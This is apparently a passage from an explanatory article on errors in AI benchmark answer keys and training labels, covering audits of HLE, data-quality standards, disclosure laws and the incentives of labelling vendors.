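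The organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed, which probably raised the share of questions with wrong official answers. A model will usually "fail" a question if its official answer is wrong. If 5% of submitted questions had wrong official answers and models solved 80% of the others, about 21% of the accepted questions would have wrong official answers. A vendor that looks for gold questions that chatbots can't answer faces the same problem.

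### Who checks the auditors

Later audits found more faults but disagreed about how many. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts and AI models check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Two expert teams proposed repairs separately, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. Some corrections concerned only the written reasoning. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score on the text questions rose from 33% to 43%, and on those whose question or answer had changed, it rose from 14% to 52%.

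Models tended to be confident in answers that were marked wrong on faulty questions, which supports using surprising answers to find errors. But using models in the audit could also bias the corrections towards answers that models already tend to give. Alibaba was also auditing a test used to compare its own Qwen models with competitors' models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8 points, near the low end of the range for the seven models with published totals, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

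*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) instead examined answers that had been marked wrong. The original grading had rejected 98 answers to 202 physics questions from the same exam. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to faulty questions or answer keys, four to grading mistakes and eight to the model's errors. Zhai and colleagues were less confident that the test was at fault, and had classed as uncertain most of the physics questions they could not initially accept. An audit of rejected answers also misses every question where the model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key.

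These audits had conflicts of interest and blind spots, but other researchers can read the same questions and challenge the corrections. They can't do that with the private preference data behind a commercial model.

The certificates that vendors usually show buyers don't establish whether the labels are correct. A SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate mainly concern how a company protects and handles information. ISO 9001 covers quality management, but an auditor can confirm, for example, that a vendor reviews 5% of its labels without judging whether any of them is right. The most relevant standard is ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for machine learning, which includes guidance on organising labelling but doesn't set a maximum share of bad preference labels.

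Developers can also comply with two disclosure laws, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, without revealing how often raters agreed or how many labels turned out to be wrong. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, mostly for regulators who ask to see the documentation. AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a public summary of training data that includes the types of labels.

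When payment depends on meeting an agreed standard, as it does under Labelbox's terms, the vendor has a reason to find errors before delivery, but also a reason to prefer a standard that is easy to meet. For example, a batch can have a high average agreement rate even if raters often disagree on pairs of responses that are close in quality. Raters who all follow a bad rule will also agree with each other, so Label Studio advises buyers to ask for the instructions along with the scores.

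A lab that finds bad data can ask for a replacement or change vendors without disclosing the problem publicly. Disclosure would show competitors what data the lab buys and raise doubts about models it has already trained. Raters often notice problems first, but some, like Katya at Mercor, never learn which lab they are working for. If she saw colleagues submitting chatbot answers, she could report it only to Mercor, the company selling those answers to the lab.
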